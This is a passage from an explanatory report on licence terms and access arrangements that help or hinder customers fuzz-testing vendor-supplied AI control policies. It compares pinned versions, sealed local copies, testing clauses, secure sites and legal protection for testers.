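A licence can forbid a test that the interface would allow, or forbid publishing the results. Some database licences have long banned customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Lawyers call these bans DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose published comparison displeased Oracle in the 1980s. A similar clause in an agent's licence would let an operator test the policy but not warn other operators about the result without the vendor's permission.

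Terms of service for language models commonly restrict training competing models on their outputs. A similar clause in a contract for a control policy would be a serious problem for Delta, which trains its challenger on the agent's recorded behaviour. The challenger does the same job as the vendor's product, sometimes better, so a vendor could plausibly call it a competitor. Copying the policy to fuzz the copy would be even riskier. A crash monitor uses the same recordings but doesn't control anything, so a clause about competing products might not cover it.

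MDPFuzz and random testing don't train a rival policy, so these restrictions hardly affect them. A broad ban on automated or excessive use could still prohibit both. Contracts for control policies are rarely public, so it is hard to know how common these terms are.

### What a customer can ask for

Each of these remedies solves some of the problems and leaves others:

| Remedy | Slow or costly calls | Silent changes | Logging of tests | Forbidden tests | Access to weights |
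|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | No | Yes, if the vendor complies | No | No | No |
| Sealed local copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it runs offline | No | No |
| Testing clause | If it sets limits and prices | Requires notice | Restricts use of the logs | Yes | No |
| Secure site | Usually | Yes, during the visit | Depends on who runs the site | Yes, for agreed tests | Yes |
| Legal protection | No | No | No | Yes | No |

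A customer should at least require a pinned version, which means that the vendor promises to keep one named version running and returns its name with every action. Testers can replay observations to check whether the vendor is keeping that promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a certificate state the model version, the safety settings and the route by which users reach the model, and that it lapse after any important change. For a control policy, the certificate should also name the filters and the number of actions executed per call.

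A fuzzer would benefit most from a sealed local copy of the agent, an encrypted or compiled program that the customer runs on their own machine. Calls are then free, the network adds no delay, and a checksum proves that the file hasn't changed. Local calls can also be very fast. For example, *VLAgents* (2026), a server for robot policies, passes data through shared memory when the policy and the simulator are on the same machine.

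The vendor may object to letting customers run the agent locally because a determined customer might extract and steal the policy, which takes up less than 3 megabytes if it has 690,000 parameters. But serving the agent remotely protects it less than it seems to, because a customer who can make 100 million calls can also train a good imitation. Very large robot models are harder to supply for local use, since the customer needs suitable hardware to run them.

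Either arrangement should include a testing clause, which costs little. The clause should allow automated tests at a stated rate and price, let the customer train challengers and monitors for testing only, bar the vendor from training on the test inputs without consent, and specify who may see the results. It should also require a reset command and unfiltered error messages, because these are easy to forget and a test campaign can fail without them.

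A secure site gives testers more access by letting them examine the weights without taking them away. This is at an early stage for leading AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used protected hardware, but only on small systems not in production. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) says outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access to closed models.

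The cost of a visit to inspect the weights could be hard to justify for an ordinary control policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for its most basic level of audit, which relies largely on the company's own statements. Those figures are for auditing a whole AI company, and inspecting one small network should cost far less. But nobody has measured how many more failures a fuzzer would find with the weights. A customer with a limited budget should probably get fast local calls to the policy first, and ask for the weights if a rare failure could cause great harm.

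Legal protection matters most to testers who have no contract with the vendor, such as academic researchers and journalists. A vendor or a legislature could promise that good-faith testers won't be sued or lose their accounts. Fuzzing could still be impractical, because that promise wouldn't give testers a faster server or a reset command.

Customers can also put pressure on vendors by refusing to buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason. A telecoms operator comparing two vendors can do the same without any new law.
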